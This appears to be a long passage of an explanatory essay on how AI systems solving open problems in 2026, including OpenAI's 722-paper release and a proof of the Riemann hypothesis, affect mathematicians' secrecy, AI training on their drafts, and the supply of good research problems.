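Mathematicians need their colleagues' comments less if a model can find the gaps in an argument, so AI could make them more secretive even if the risk of others racing them to a result stayed the same. A student might have reason to hide an idea that a professor could share freely.

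The calculation so far assumes that nobody else will solve the problem first if the researcher stays silent. If there is a 20% chance that somebody will, silence is worth only 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points, and the threshold rises to 52%.

Problems on public lists now carry this risk. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field". Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, asked Claude to pick the three most promising problems from lists in algebraic combinatorics, a subject that links algebra with counting. He then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on them. He contributed no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going. They produced papers claiming to solve two of the three problems, each in a couple of hours. He had not checked the proofs carefully or formalised them, but he thought the papers might have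 been worth sending to a referee.

Anyone with a subscription can do the same, so keeping quiet about a listed problem offers little protection. Keeping quiet does protect an unpublished question or an approach nobody else would think of, both of which Tao considers scarce. If mathematicians keep these private, others will have fewer fruitful problems to work on, even if mathematicians think of as many as before.

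It is hard to estimate q from the single case of Navier–Stokes. Few problems are as famous, and most rumours about unfinished work probably lead nobody to spend millions of dollars. But OpenAI tried about 4,000 research problems for its October release, so a problem doesn't have to be famous for a company to try it. Willison sees a parallel in computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find the flaw.

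One researcher's silence also hurts others. If everyone in a field keeps quiet, each researcher gets 40 points, when each could have had 60 by sharing safely. Auffinger fears that mathematicians, especially those still building careers, will "optimize locally" in this way and weaken a culture that has helped them all.

### Wiles and older secrets

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem almost entirely in secret for about seven years. He began in 1986, after Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of cubic curves. To avoid suspicion, Wiles published older work in instalments. He later said that casual conversations about Fermat attracted too much interest for him to concentrate, though he also wanted to be the one to finish the proof.

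Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and within months the people checking it found a serious gap. He needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to repair it. If he had shared his work earlier, more readers might have found the gap sooner. He had also depended on other people's openness, since he would have had no reason to start without Ribet's published theorem.

Wiles could keep quiet for seven years because hardly anyone else thought the conjecture was within reach. If a mathematician tried this today, someone else's AI agents would be much more likely to solve the problem independently. AI therefore makes both long secrecy and early sharing less attractive, and the most likely result may be that mathematicians keep quiet for a short time and then publish in a hurry.

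Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy earned their living partly by keeping their methods secret. They challenged one another to public contests, and a private method for solving cubic equations let its owner set problems that a rival couldn't answer. Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano his method only after Cardano promised not to reveal it. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that somebody else had found it earlier. Journals later gave mathematicians a reason to publish, because whoever published a proof got the credit. That incentive still works for finished proofs, but it does little for somebody who has only a good idea of how to find one.

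*We again need Secret Notebooks for math research!*, a blog post from September, recommends that mathematicians return to keeping secret notebooks. Its model is Descartes, who used one to record a discovery about solids. For a solid such as a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2 (8 − 12 + 6 for the cube). Historians disagree about whether Descartes quite stated this formula, but his notes did little for his reputation. Leonhard Euler published it more than a century later, and it now bears Euler's name.

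Biologists have sometimes moved towards sharing more. Auffinger gives the example of the Human Genome Project, whose Bermuda Principles asked scientists to make DNA sequences public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to ensure proper recognition for the people who produced such data, and gave responsibilities to funding agencies as well as researchers. Auffinger doesn't know what the mathematical equivalent would be. A DNA sequence is also easier to recognise in somebody else's paper than an idea for a proof.

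### Looking up a draft and training on it

A mathematician who tells no colleague about an idea may still type it into an AI system. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him on the 6 September calls that its model had not looked up user data. He says he then asked again whether it had trained on their sessions and got no answer.

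Looking up data means a person or an agent opens a stored conversation and reads it. A company with proper records can check whether this happened. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released.

During training, software shows the model many examples and slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A draft can influence these numbers without any employee reading it, and afterwards it is usually impossible to tell which ones it changed. A company can also learn from which answers users accept or reject. Two experts who spend months throwing out bad proofs and keeping the useful steps leave a record of the judgement that a model needs.

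OpenAI denied looking at the pair's work but admitted it could not rule out a contribution from "de-identified data", meaning conversations with names and other personal details removed. Removing those details protects someone who has asked about an illness, but an idea for a proof is just as useful without its author's name.

Willison had long wondered what companies mean when they say they use data "to improve model performance". He once asked an OpenAI employee whether a password-like key from one user's session could turn up in another user's answer. The employee said the company took great pains to prevent this but wouldn't describe how. Even a perfect safeguard against such leaks might not protect a mathematician's draft, because a model could learn a useful method from it without repeating any of its sentences.

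The pair's drafts probably didn't decide the outcome. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result needs no force while the pair's does. The official problem also mentions forcing, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, so a model could have learned of the approach from public sources. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have had any influence. That statement would cover the breakthrough in August, but not the earlier months of the pair's work, which had lasted about a year.

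OpenAI could narrow the question further by stating which of the pair's sessions, if any, it used for training. To settle it, the company would have to train a second model without those sessions and compare the two, which would be extremely expensive.

### What the terms allow

Whether OpenAI may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. It may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to Axios. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises not to train on inputs or outputs from business and university accounts unless the customer opts in. The promise also covers software that uses OpenAI's models directly. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it began asking personal users whether it could train on their conversations but excluded business accounts.

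Some universities have gone further than the default. Sonoma State University's *Will my information be used to train ChatGPT’s models?* says a system-wide agreement prevents OpenAI from using staff and student conversations to train its models or improve its services.

| OpenAI account | May the company train on conversations? |
|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Business, Enterprise or Edu | No, unless the customer opts in |
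| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Not by default |
| University account under Sonoma State's agreement | No |

Joint work stays private only if every co-author keeps it private. If three co-authors use a university's protected AI service and the fourth pastes the draft into a personal account with the usual settings, the AI company may train on all of it. OpenAI's admission suggests that at least some of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work fell under terms that allowed training.

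A company that promises not to train on what mathematicians share may still use it in other ways. OpenAI offers selected academics free access to its leading models, and each can invite up to four collaborators. But *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme's help page, says OpenAI may use what participants share to study how people use ChatGPT, and may combine it with public data. OpenAI promises to publish the findings only in aggregate, without identifying anyone, but its staff could still learn from such a study that many specialists had suddenly become interested in one method. There is no sign that OpenAI has used such information to choose which problems to work on, but a mathematician worried about rumours might want the terms to forbid it.

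In *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, Dehaye (2026) urges mathematicians to find out what data AI companies hold about them. Dehaye, a former number theorist, helps people such as Uber drivers get their data from online platforms. European data protection law lets people request the personal data a company has about them. In 2021 he helped members of the European Parliament and data regulators request their embeddings, the lists of numbers a system uses to represent a person or a text. He wants mathematicians to make similar requests about the AI systems they think with, and to analyse the replies together. The replies might show which drafts a company had kept, but probably not what a model had learned from them.

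### Competing with customers

In October Buckmaster accused AI companies of strip-mining mathematicians' data, including unpublished work, private notes and grant applications. He also accused them of "an egregious conflict of interest", saying they compete against their own customers with unlimited resources and with internal models the customers can't use. He thinks the same problem exists outside mathematics.

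The charge about data is too broad if it refers to business and university accounts, where the standard terms rule out training. The conflict of interest is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on misuse of data, so a better privacy contract would not have prevented it. Even if OpenAI learned nothing from Buckmaster's sessions, it still sold him a tool for his research and then, after hearing a rumour, used a stronger tool to finish a closely related problem before he could.

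In *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»*, Alonso (2026) says that Buckmaster wants stricter regulation, independently funded open-source models, and a system of academic credit that no longer rewards speed. A university could run an open model on its own computers so that drafts would never reach a company that might compete with their authors, though ideas could still spread through gossip. If the open model were weaker, researchers would have to decide how much help to give up for privacy.

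Buckmaster is less gloomy about the race. He compares OpenAI's system to Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and notes that a phone now plays far better chess. He expects computing on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run to become more widely available too. In the short term, wider access could make secrecy more tempting, since many more people could overtake a researcher who shares ideas. But he thinks the race to be first to solve a famous problem is over. If universities came to agree, more mathematicians would, like the professor in the table, lose nothing by sharing.

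### What mathematicians have done since September

The evidence that mathematicians have become more secretive is only anecdotal, and the clearest examples come from Auffinger. By 22 September, colleagues had told him they would no longer post papers on arXiv, the website where most mathematicians share their work before a journal publishes it. He had also seen students and other trainees rush papers online because they feared somebody else would quickly carry out a strategy they had already outlined. He had begun telling his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work.

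Rushing out a paper and refusing to post one are opposite responses to the same fear. The person who wrote the post about secret notebooks had already put a paper online the weekend before OpenAI's announcement, explaining in it that the mathematical world would look different a week later. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have done either, or how many speakers have withheld results from talks.

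There is even less evidence that mathematicians have moved to local models or obtained better contracts. In April, OpenAI was already promising not to train on business and university data. In November, its academic programme began including Plus subscriptions in new grants, but the subscription type mainly determines features and usage limits.

Some mathematicians have continued to share their ideas. Anderson published his prompts and the models' papers, partly to persuade sceptics of what public models could do. Buckmaster had more reason than most to be cautious, but he still spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on 19 October.

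Comparing the date of the first public talk about a result with the date its paper appears online could help show whether mathematicians are sharing less. They have often spoken about their work months before posting it. If they now wait until the paper is public to give talks, that gap should shrink. A count of new preprints would be less useful, because AI helps people write more papers, while fear makes some post early and others not at all.

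## What happened to the stock of open problems after the warning?

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after Tao's warning, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a leading conjecture about quantum computers followed in November. These results partly test the warning, because they show which parts of mathematics lost their best-known problems.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

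Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that OpenAI's September announcement of more than 100 unnamed solutions confirmed gossip mathematicians had been hearing for weeks. Two of the October papers are dated 18 and 30 September, so OpenAI had some of its results well before anyone else could see them. Someone working on one of those problems in late September had no way of finding out that OpenAI had already solved it.

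The company tried about 4,000 problems but didn't explain in its announcement how it chose them. A problem has to be written down before anyone can give it to a model, so well-known problems probably had a better chance of being chosen. The published results cover number theory, geometry, algebra, topology, combinatorics, probability, mathematical physics and theoretical computer science.

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts about 234 problems as fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of about 100 more. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which made it much harder in October to believe that AI was mainly good at finding exceptions. That view had still been plausible because AI's most famous successes of the spring and summer, on unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture, were counterexamples.

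By 8 October, OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from the 719 papers then remaining, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, even for the formalised results.

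OpenAI withdrew the missing three papers after one day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, dated 18 September, dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems. Counting the 14 papers that needed repairs, OpenAI had found faults in a little over 2% of the collection within four days. Few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign, so the formalised results are much safer than the rest.

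### Three of the results

Problem 180 in the release is Barnette's conjecture, from 1969. It concerns solids with flat faces and no dents, on which exactly three edges meet at every corner and every face has an even number of sides. David Barnette conjectured that on any such solid you can walk along the edges, visit every corner exactly once and end where you began. On a cube, you can follow three edges of the top face, go down, follow three edges of the bottom face in the opposite direction and go back up. The difficulty is proving that a route exists no matter how many faces the solid has.

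Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who had worked on this conjecture on and off for 24 years. Boggan had no career at stake, but when OpenAI's model apparently proved the conjecture, he lost a problem he had enjoyed working on for thousands of hours. The news made him sad "in a far-off way".

The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the prime numbers. Mathematicians can predict roughly how many primes there are below a large number x, and Bernhard Riemann showed that the error in the prediction depends on the zeros of the zeta function. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Each one adds a wave to the count of primes, with a height of roughly x^σ, where σ is the zero's horizontal position, so zeros further to the right cause larger errors. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the middle line, at ½, which is the best possible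 case for the prediction.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip, and the sliver gets thinner higher up. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by showing that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so none lie to the left of 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the new theorem limits the error in the predicted count to roughly 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^40.

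The Lean version of the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake about what the model proved. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving so much without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its usual procedure, so it probably took far more computing than the average result, which needed three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

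It was also an exception to Tao's complaint about answers without explanations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". Four other papers in the release cited the proof, and a follow-up appeared within days.

The third result answers a version of a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900. He wanted a procedure that could decide whether any given equation, built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. For example, x³ + y³ = 6 has no solution in whole numbers, but x = 17/21 and y = 37/21 solve it. A computer can find such a solution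 by trying pairs of fractions, but a billion failed attempts would not prove that no solution exists.

One way to extend the 1970 theorem would be to find an equation containing a number t that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is whole. A procedure for fractions could then answer every question about whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such an equation, but OpenAI's model proved without one that there is no procedure for fractions either. The 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, both unconfirmed on 10 October. If either is wrong, this proof fails too, just as three papers failed on 7 October because of one wrong sign.

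### Percolation and the Langlands program

Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal in 2022, partly for his work on percolation, the study of how a liquid finds its way through a random network of pores. A typical question is what happens when the density of open pores is just high enough for the liquid to get through. Two days after the release, he wrote that OpenAI claimed to have solved every major open problem he had ever raised in public, whether in a talk, lecture, article or grant proposal. He had expected a few of them to be there, but not "all at once" and not "with such nonchalance."

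Calegari (2026) quotes this lament in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, but his own field fared very differently. He works on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that link equations to highly symmetric functions, and writes that the release "made barely a dent" on its two general problems, reciprocity and functoriality.

A simple example of reciprocity concerns which primes divide numbers of the form x² + 1. Apart from 2, they are exactly the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For example, 5 divides 2² + 1, 13 divides 5² + 1 and 17 divides 4² + 1, but 3, 7 and 11 never divide a number of this form. Mathematicians expect other equations to have rules too, though usually far more elaborate ones. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing such rules for a large class of cubic equations. Functoriality would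 let mathematicians carry rules from one setting to another.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two men counted. Duminil-Copin went through a list of specific questions he had made public, each of which a company could give to a model. Calegari asked about general conjectures that cover infinitely many cases and take a lot of theory even to state. If he had gone through his own old talks, he might have found solved problems there too. One of the two papers behind the result on Hilbert's question deals with a special case of reciprocity, so the release did have some connection to his field.

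Still, this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Duminil-Copin's problems were the ones a leading expert had recommended to students, colleagues and funders. At least for one field, they are as close as anyone has come to the list of fruitful problems that Tao's argument requires. OpenAI claimed to have solved the major ones all at once. But this is only one person's list, and he wrote before anyone could have checked many of the proofs.

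Goldberg's field lies between these two. She is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works where combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science meet. She hadn't believed that AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July. By late September, a model could solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including ones she had tried and failed to solve. But she expected really deep problems to stay out of AI's reach and take decades.

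### The Riemann hypothesis

Most mathematicians would have put the Riemann hypothesis among those deep problems. In August, after Anthropic's partial result on the zeros, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November.

Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, found the proof with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier setting and then steered towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was closer to a collaboration than most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt to one agent.

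Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean are probably more than people have ever written by hand. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step, which makes it less likely that a fault in one checker let a false step through.

On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would also have to examine the statement. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which support Lean and its main library, accepted on 21 November that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis in its classical form, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version for a family of related functions.

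Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Experts had only just worked through OpenAI's weaker theorem when the stronger one made its conclusion about the zeros redundant. They can still learn from the method in the weaker theorem's 199-page paper, which may for now be more useful to them than the stronger proof.

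The proof of the generalised hypothesis also settled a large class of smaller problems, though nobody has counted them. Number theorists had often proved a theorem by assuming the hypothesis, then tried to prove it without that assumption. In 1997 four mathematicians used the hypothesis to prove that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof without it took years of work on sharper methods. There is now little reason to start a project like Helfgott's, because the hypothesis is a theorem.

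People remained interested in the primes, at least at first. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Also in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009 about what quantum computers can do. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits by reading as few of them as possible. For some structured inputs, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that this can't happen on most inputs if the bits are random.

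They reduced the question to one about polynomials. If a quantum computer makes only a few reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of low degree in the input bits. Write each bit as +1 or −1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial always stays between fixed limits but still varies appreciably from one input to another, then at least one bit must have an appreciable influence on it. An ordinary computer could then proceed like this:

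1. Read the bit with the most influence on the answer.
2. Put its value into the polynomial, which now has one variable fewer.
3. Repeat until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer.

If there is always an influential bit to read, the computer finishes after a reasonable number of reads on most inputs.

The case of degree one is easy. Suppose a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ always lies between −1 and 1. Choosing the signs of the x's to make the sum as large or as small as possible shows that |a₁| + … + |aₙ| is at most 1. For random bits, the variance, which measures how much the polynomial varies, is

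a₁² + … + aₙ² ≤ (largest |aᵢ|) × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) ≤ largest |aᵢ|.

So at least one bit has a weight as large as the variance. In higher degrees, terms such as x₁x₂x₃ multiply bits together, so this short argument no longer works.

The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. That method relies on a repeating pattern in its input, which a random string doesn't have.

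OpenAI's internal model and Alpöge's work with Claude accounted for most of the famous problems solved after 8 September. None of the autumn's most famous proofs came from Google DeepMind, although Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had listed Google alongside Anthropic that day as a company reporting advances in mathematics.

### What was still open in December

Six Millennium Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026, and AI had solved two of them by December. The other four were still open:

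- **P versus NP.** If a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, can it always find a solution quickly too?
- **The Hodge conjecture.** Do certain features of a high-dimensional shape always come from smaller shapes that equations can describe?
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.** Can mathematicians tell from a particular function how plentiful the fractional solutions of certain cubic equations are?
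- **Yang–Mills and the mass gap.** Can the theory behind the strong nuclear force be made mathematically rigorous, and does it then predict a smallest possible mass above zero for its particles?

OpenAI's agents had worked on all four problems in September, but the company announced no solutions. Some of its October papers were related to these problems. The withdrawn paper addressed a case of the Hodge conjecture, and the second paper behind the result on Hilbert's question concerns elliptic curves, the subject of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

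Calegari's post shows that the general questions of the Langlands program, which are not on the Millennium list, were still open on 1 November. He also describes a problem that has interested him since he was 15. Leonhard Euler found that 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … equals π²/6, but nobody has found a similar formula for 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …. Number theorists have a satisfying explanation of how the second sum should behave, but it depends partly on Grothendieck's unproved period conjecture.

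This list may not stay accurate for long. Anyone drawing it up in August would have included the Riemann hypothesis, probably near the top.

| Field | Results since 8 September | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Proofs claimed for every major problem Duminil-Copin had publicly raised | Only major problems he had not raised in public, if the proofs hold |
| Number theory | The Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version; Hilbert's question for fractions | Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer; the general Langlands conjectures; Grothendieck's period conjecture |
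| Fluid equations | Blowup with a smooth force and with none | Whether typical flows blow up |
| Theoretical computer science | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | P versus NP |
| Combinatorics | Barnette's conjecture; some of the 68 difficult Erdős problems | 51 of the 68, at the end of October |
| Algebraic geometry | A withdrawn proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture | The Hodge conjecture |

### How far has the stock fallen?

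OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried, which supports Tao's remark in October that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computing. But most of those attempts used one agent for a few hours, so they don't show what 10,000 agents could do with the rest.

A low overall rate can also hide a higher rate among the best problems. According to Leech and colleagues, one day's release included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that ProofAtlas's language models rank as most important. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, it apparently solved at least 18% of those it tried, compared with 9% for the whole set even when partial results count. Importance isn't the same as difficulty, but the comparison gives no sign that important problems were less likely to be solved.

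The 68 difficult Erdős problems that Bloom chose in advance are a better sample. Seventeen were solved by the end of October, all within three months of the list's creation. At that rate, the other 51 would be solved in less than a year, whereas AI's pace over the summer had suggested about five years for the whole list. The remaining problems may well be harder, though.

The evidence for depletion is strongest in percolation and in the parts of combinatorics where people share lists of precise questions. In number theory, AI solved the most famous problem and many that depended on it, but much of the Langlands program is still open. Four Millennium problems are also still open, though each would be a reckless choice for a doctoral thesis.

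Goldberg had described that difficulty in September, before most of these results were public. She wrote that it had become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find suitable problems for doctoral students. She said next month's model could probably do in minutes whatever a student could do in four years of hard thought, while the problems beyond AI would take decades. If she is right, a supervisor in her field can run out of problems to offer students even though thousands remain unsolved.

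## Can good new problems be found fast enough?

When Tao called the supply of good open problems "non-renewable", he implied that mathematicians won't find enough new ones. There has never been an organised way of producing them. Mathematicians have mostly come across good problems while working on something else, and have often taken decades to see how good they were.

### Where good problems have come from

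Even a problem solved long ago can lead to new ones. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes. In 1737 Leonhard Euler found a different proof, which opened the way to analytic number theory, as Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, told Beijing Daily in October 2026. It begins with sums of fractions. For the primes 2 and 3,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 2 × 3/2 = 3.

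Multiplying out the brackets gives 1/n exactly once for every n that has no prime factors except 2 and 3. For example, 1/12 comes from 1/4 × 1/3. With one bracket for every prime, the result is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound. If there were only finitely many primes, this sum would equal a product of finitely many finite numbers, which is impossible because that product is finite.

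Euler's proof only confirmed what Euclid knew, but it connected the primes with infinite sums, which raised new questions. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet adapted the method to show, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7. In 1859, 122 years after Euler's proof, Bernhard Riemann replaced each n in the sum with a power of n, allowed the power to be a complex number, and arrived at his hypothesis.

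Failed attempts have been just as productive. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians have long suspected there are infinitely many pairs. Euler's method would prove this if the sum of 1/p over all twin primes grew without limit, but Viggo Brun showed in 1920 that it doesn't. Brun started with the ancient method of crossing out multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on. To count what is left, you subtract the multiples of 2 and of 3, add back the multiples of 6 because you have subtracted them twice, and continue. With ten primes there are 1,024 terms, and their rounding errors can add up to more than the answer. Brun found that he could stop early and still get useful bounds on the count.

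Brun never proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but his method grew into a field called sieve theory. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) traces the field from Brun through Atle Selberg's 1947 improvement to a multidimensional sieve by James Maynard and Tao.

Other problems came from outside pure mathematics. Joseph Fourier's study of how heat spreads led people to ask which functions are sums of simple waves, and work on that question led Georg Cantor to set theory. P versus NP came from computing, and Stephen Cook stated it in 1971. A year later, Richard Karp showed that a quick method for any one of 21 well-known problems would give a quick method for all of them. One of the 21 is to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Others have since added thousands of problems to Karp's list, which is largely how mathematicians learned that Cook's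 question mattered so much.

In all these cases, somebody could have written down the first question in an afternoon, but it took many people many years to find out that it was fruitful. AI can shorten the time to a solution, but it is much less clear that it can shorten the time needed to learn whether a question is fruitful. By supplying the answer, it may also lead people to stop working on the question before they find out.

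The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July raised a new question, but AI answered it before any student had time to work on it. The Gaussian moments conjecture, which concerns averages of polynomials in random numbers, implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its author told ChatGPT about the disproof and asked whether a small counterexample might exist. ChatGPT found one with four variables without further help, and Claude then found one with three.

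### Interest can cool while questions remain

Calegari thinks mathematicians are too gloomy about losing their central problems, and his main example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube onto itself. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, so they are building blocks, as primes are for whole numbers. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to list all the finite simple groups. He declared it complete in 1983, although one difficult case took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith another two decades.

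The classification was a triumph, but Calegari also calls it a failure because interest in the subject cooled once its famous problem was solved. Good questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, a simple group with about 8 × 10^53 symmetries, exists. The Monster acts naturally on a space of 196,883 dimensions, and in 1978 John McKay noticed that the next number, 196,884, appears in a well-known formula in number theory. Richard Borcherds explained the connection in 1992, nine years after Gorenstein's announcement, and later won a Fields Medal.

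Calegari concludes that central problems are only "the most natural boundaries of our understanding". He compares the idea that solving the whole Langlands program would finish number theory to thinking the periodic table solved chemistry. The winding paths that AI bypassed still exist, but mathematicians who regret losing them have to seek them out, and departments have to hire those who do.

His example shows that a field can still have good questions after its main problem is solved, but it also supports part of Tao's worry. Many group theorists left anyway, and AI had nothing to do with it. Bessis describes the same effect on a small scale. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out a proof. He thinks that by claiming the result he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

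Tao also expects the frontiers of mathematics to keep expanding, but he would probably object that the classification was done by people who spent years on it and could tell students where the difficulties lay. Calegari acknowledges this difference, writing that for some fields OpenAI's October papers may feel as if somebody had dumped the classification in a group theorist's office in 1970, smudged and scattered over the floor. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a cleaner proof of the classification, and Calegari wants similar efforts now.

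### Sahai and Avigad

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist and colleague of Tao's at UCLA, is more impressed by AI's ideas. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he writes that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than calculate or fill in arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. He remembers fellow students who gave up mathematics because the best ones learned so much faster. He expects everyone to know that feeling now, and hopes they won't leave too. He imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one set of AI-generated ideas.

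Sahai also gives a practical reason for society to pay for this. Suppose an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion plant on principles nobody has thought of. It might prove that the plant is safe, but a theorem applies only to a mathematical model, and somebody has to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai also answers the objection that AI will make each mathematician so effective that fewer are needed. He says deep understanding takes human time, however good the tools are.

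If Sahai is right about the ideas in AI's proofs, those proofs could be a rich source of new problems. Tao gave him feedback on the essay, though Sahai says its opinions are his own. The results since March must have weakened Tao's doubts about the models' originality. Tao would probably reply that someone has to extract an idea from a proof before it can lead to new problems. He and Sahai would both like more people to do that work, but universities would have to hire them. Sahai's argument gives universities a reason to hire them but doesn't show that they will.

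Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University thinks the worry comes from too narrow a view of mathematicians' work. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he describes this view as a routine in which mathematicians try a hard problem, make up an easier version when they get stuck, solve that and then vary the details. AI has disrupted this routine. On the broader view, mathematics is a culture of rigorous reasoning that gives people concepts to think with, and "we get to choose the problems". In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), which appeared the day before Tao's warning, Avigad argued that AI's success at proving theorems hides other ways for mathematicians to use it.

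His example is the lecture Riemann had to give to qualify as a teacher at Göttingen. Riemann offered three topics, and Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture, published in 1868 after Riemann's death, introduced spaces of any number of dimensions whose curvature can vary from place to place. Einstein later built general relativity on this geometry. Avigad credits Matthew Ballard with observing that no AI training scheme could have rewarded Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and came too late.

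Tao would accept most of this, since he calls problem-solving "only a proxy" for more valuable goals in his October slides and says that pursuing it blindly has become "actively harmful". But being free to choose a problem doesn't help a student find out whether AI will solve it next month. Work like Riemann's lecture also replaces used-up problems too slowly for a student who needs a thesis in four years. The lecture was published 14 years after he gave it, and general relativity came about 60 years after it.

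Avigad also wrote that AI's solutions so far had combined available techniques. OpenAI released its 722 papers the next day. Calegari found them "atrociously written" but thought some contained "tremendous ideas".

### AI systems that pose problems

The shortage would be less worrying if AI could supply good problems as well as solutions. The August 2026 blog post *Math after AI* says that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". But Cai Yunfeng, an applied mathematician in Beijing, told Beijing Daily that AI can propose conjectures but may not be able to judge which are worth studying.

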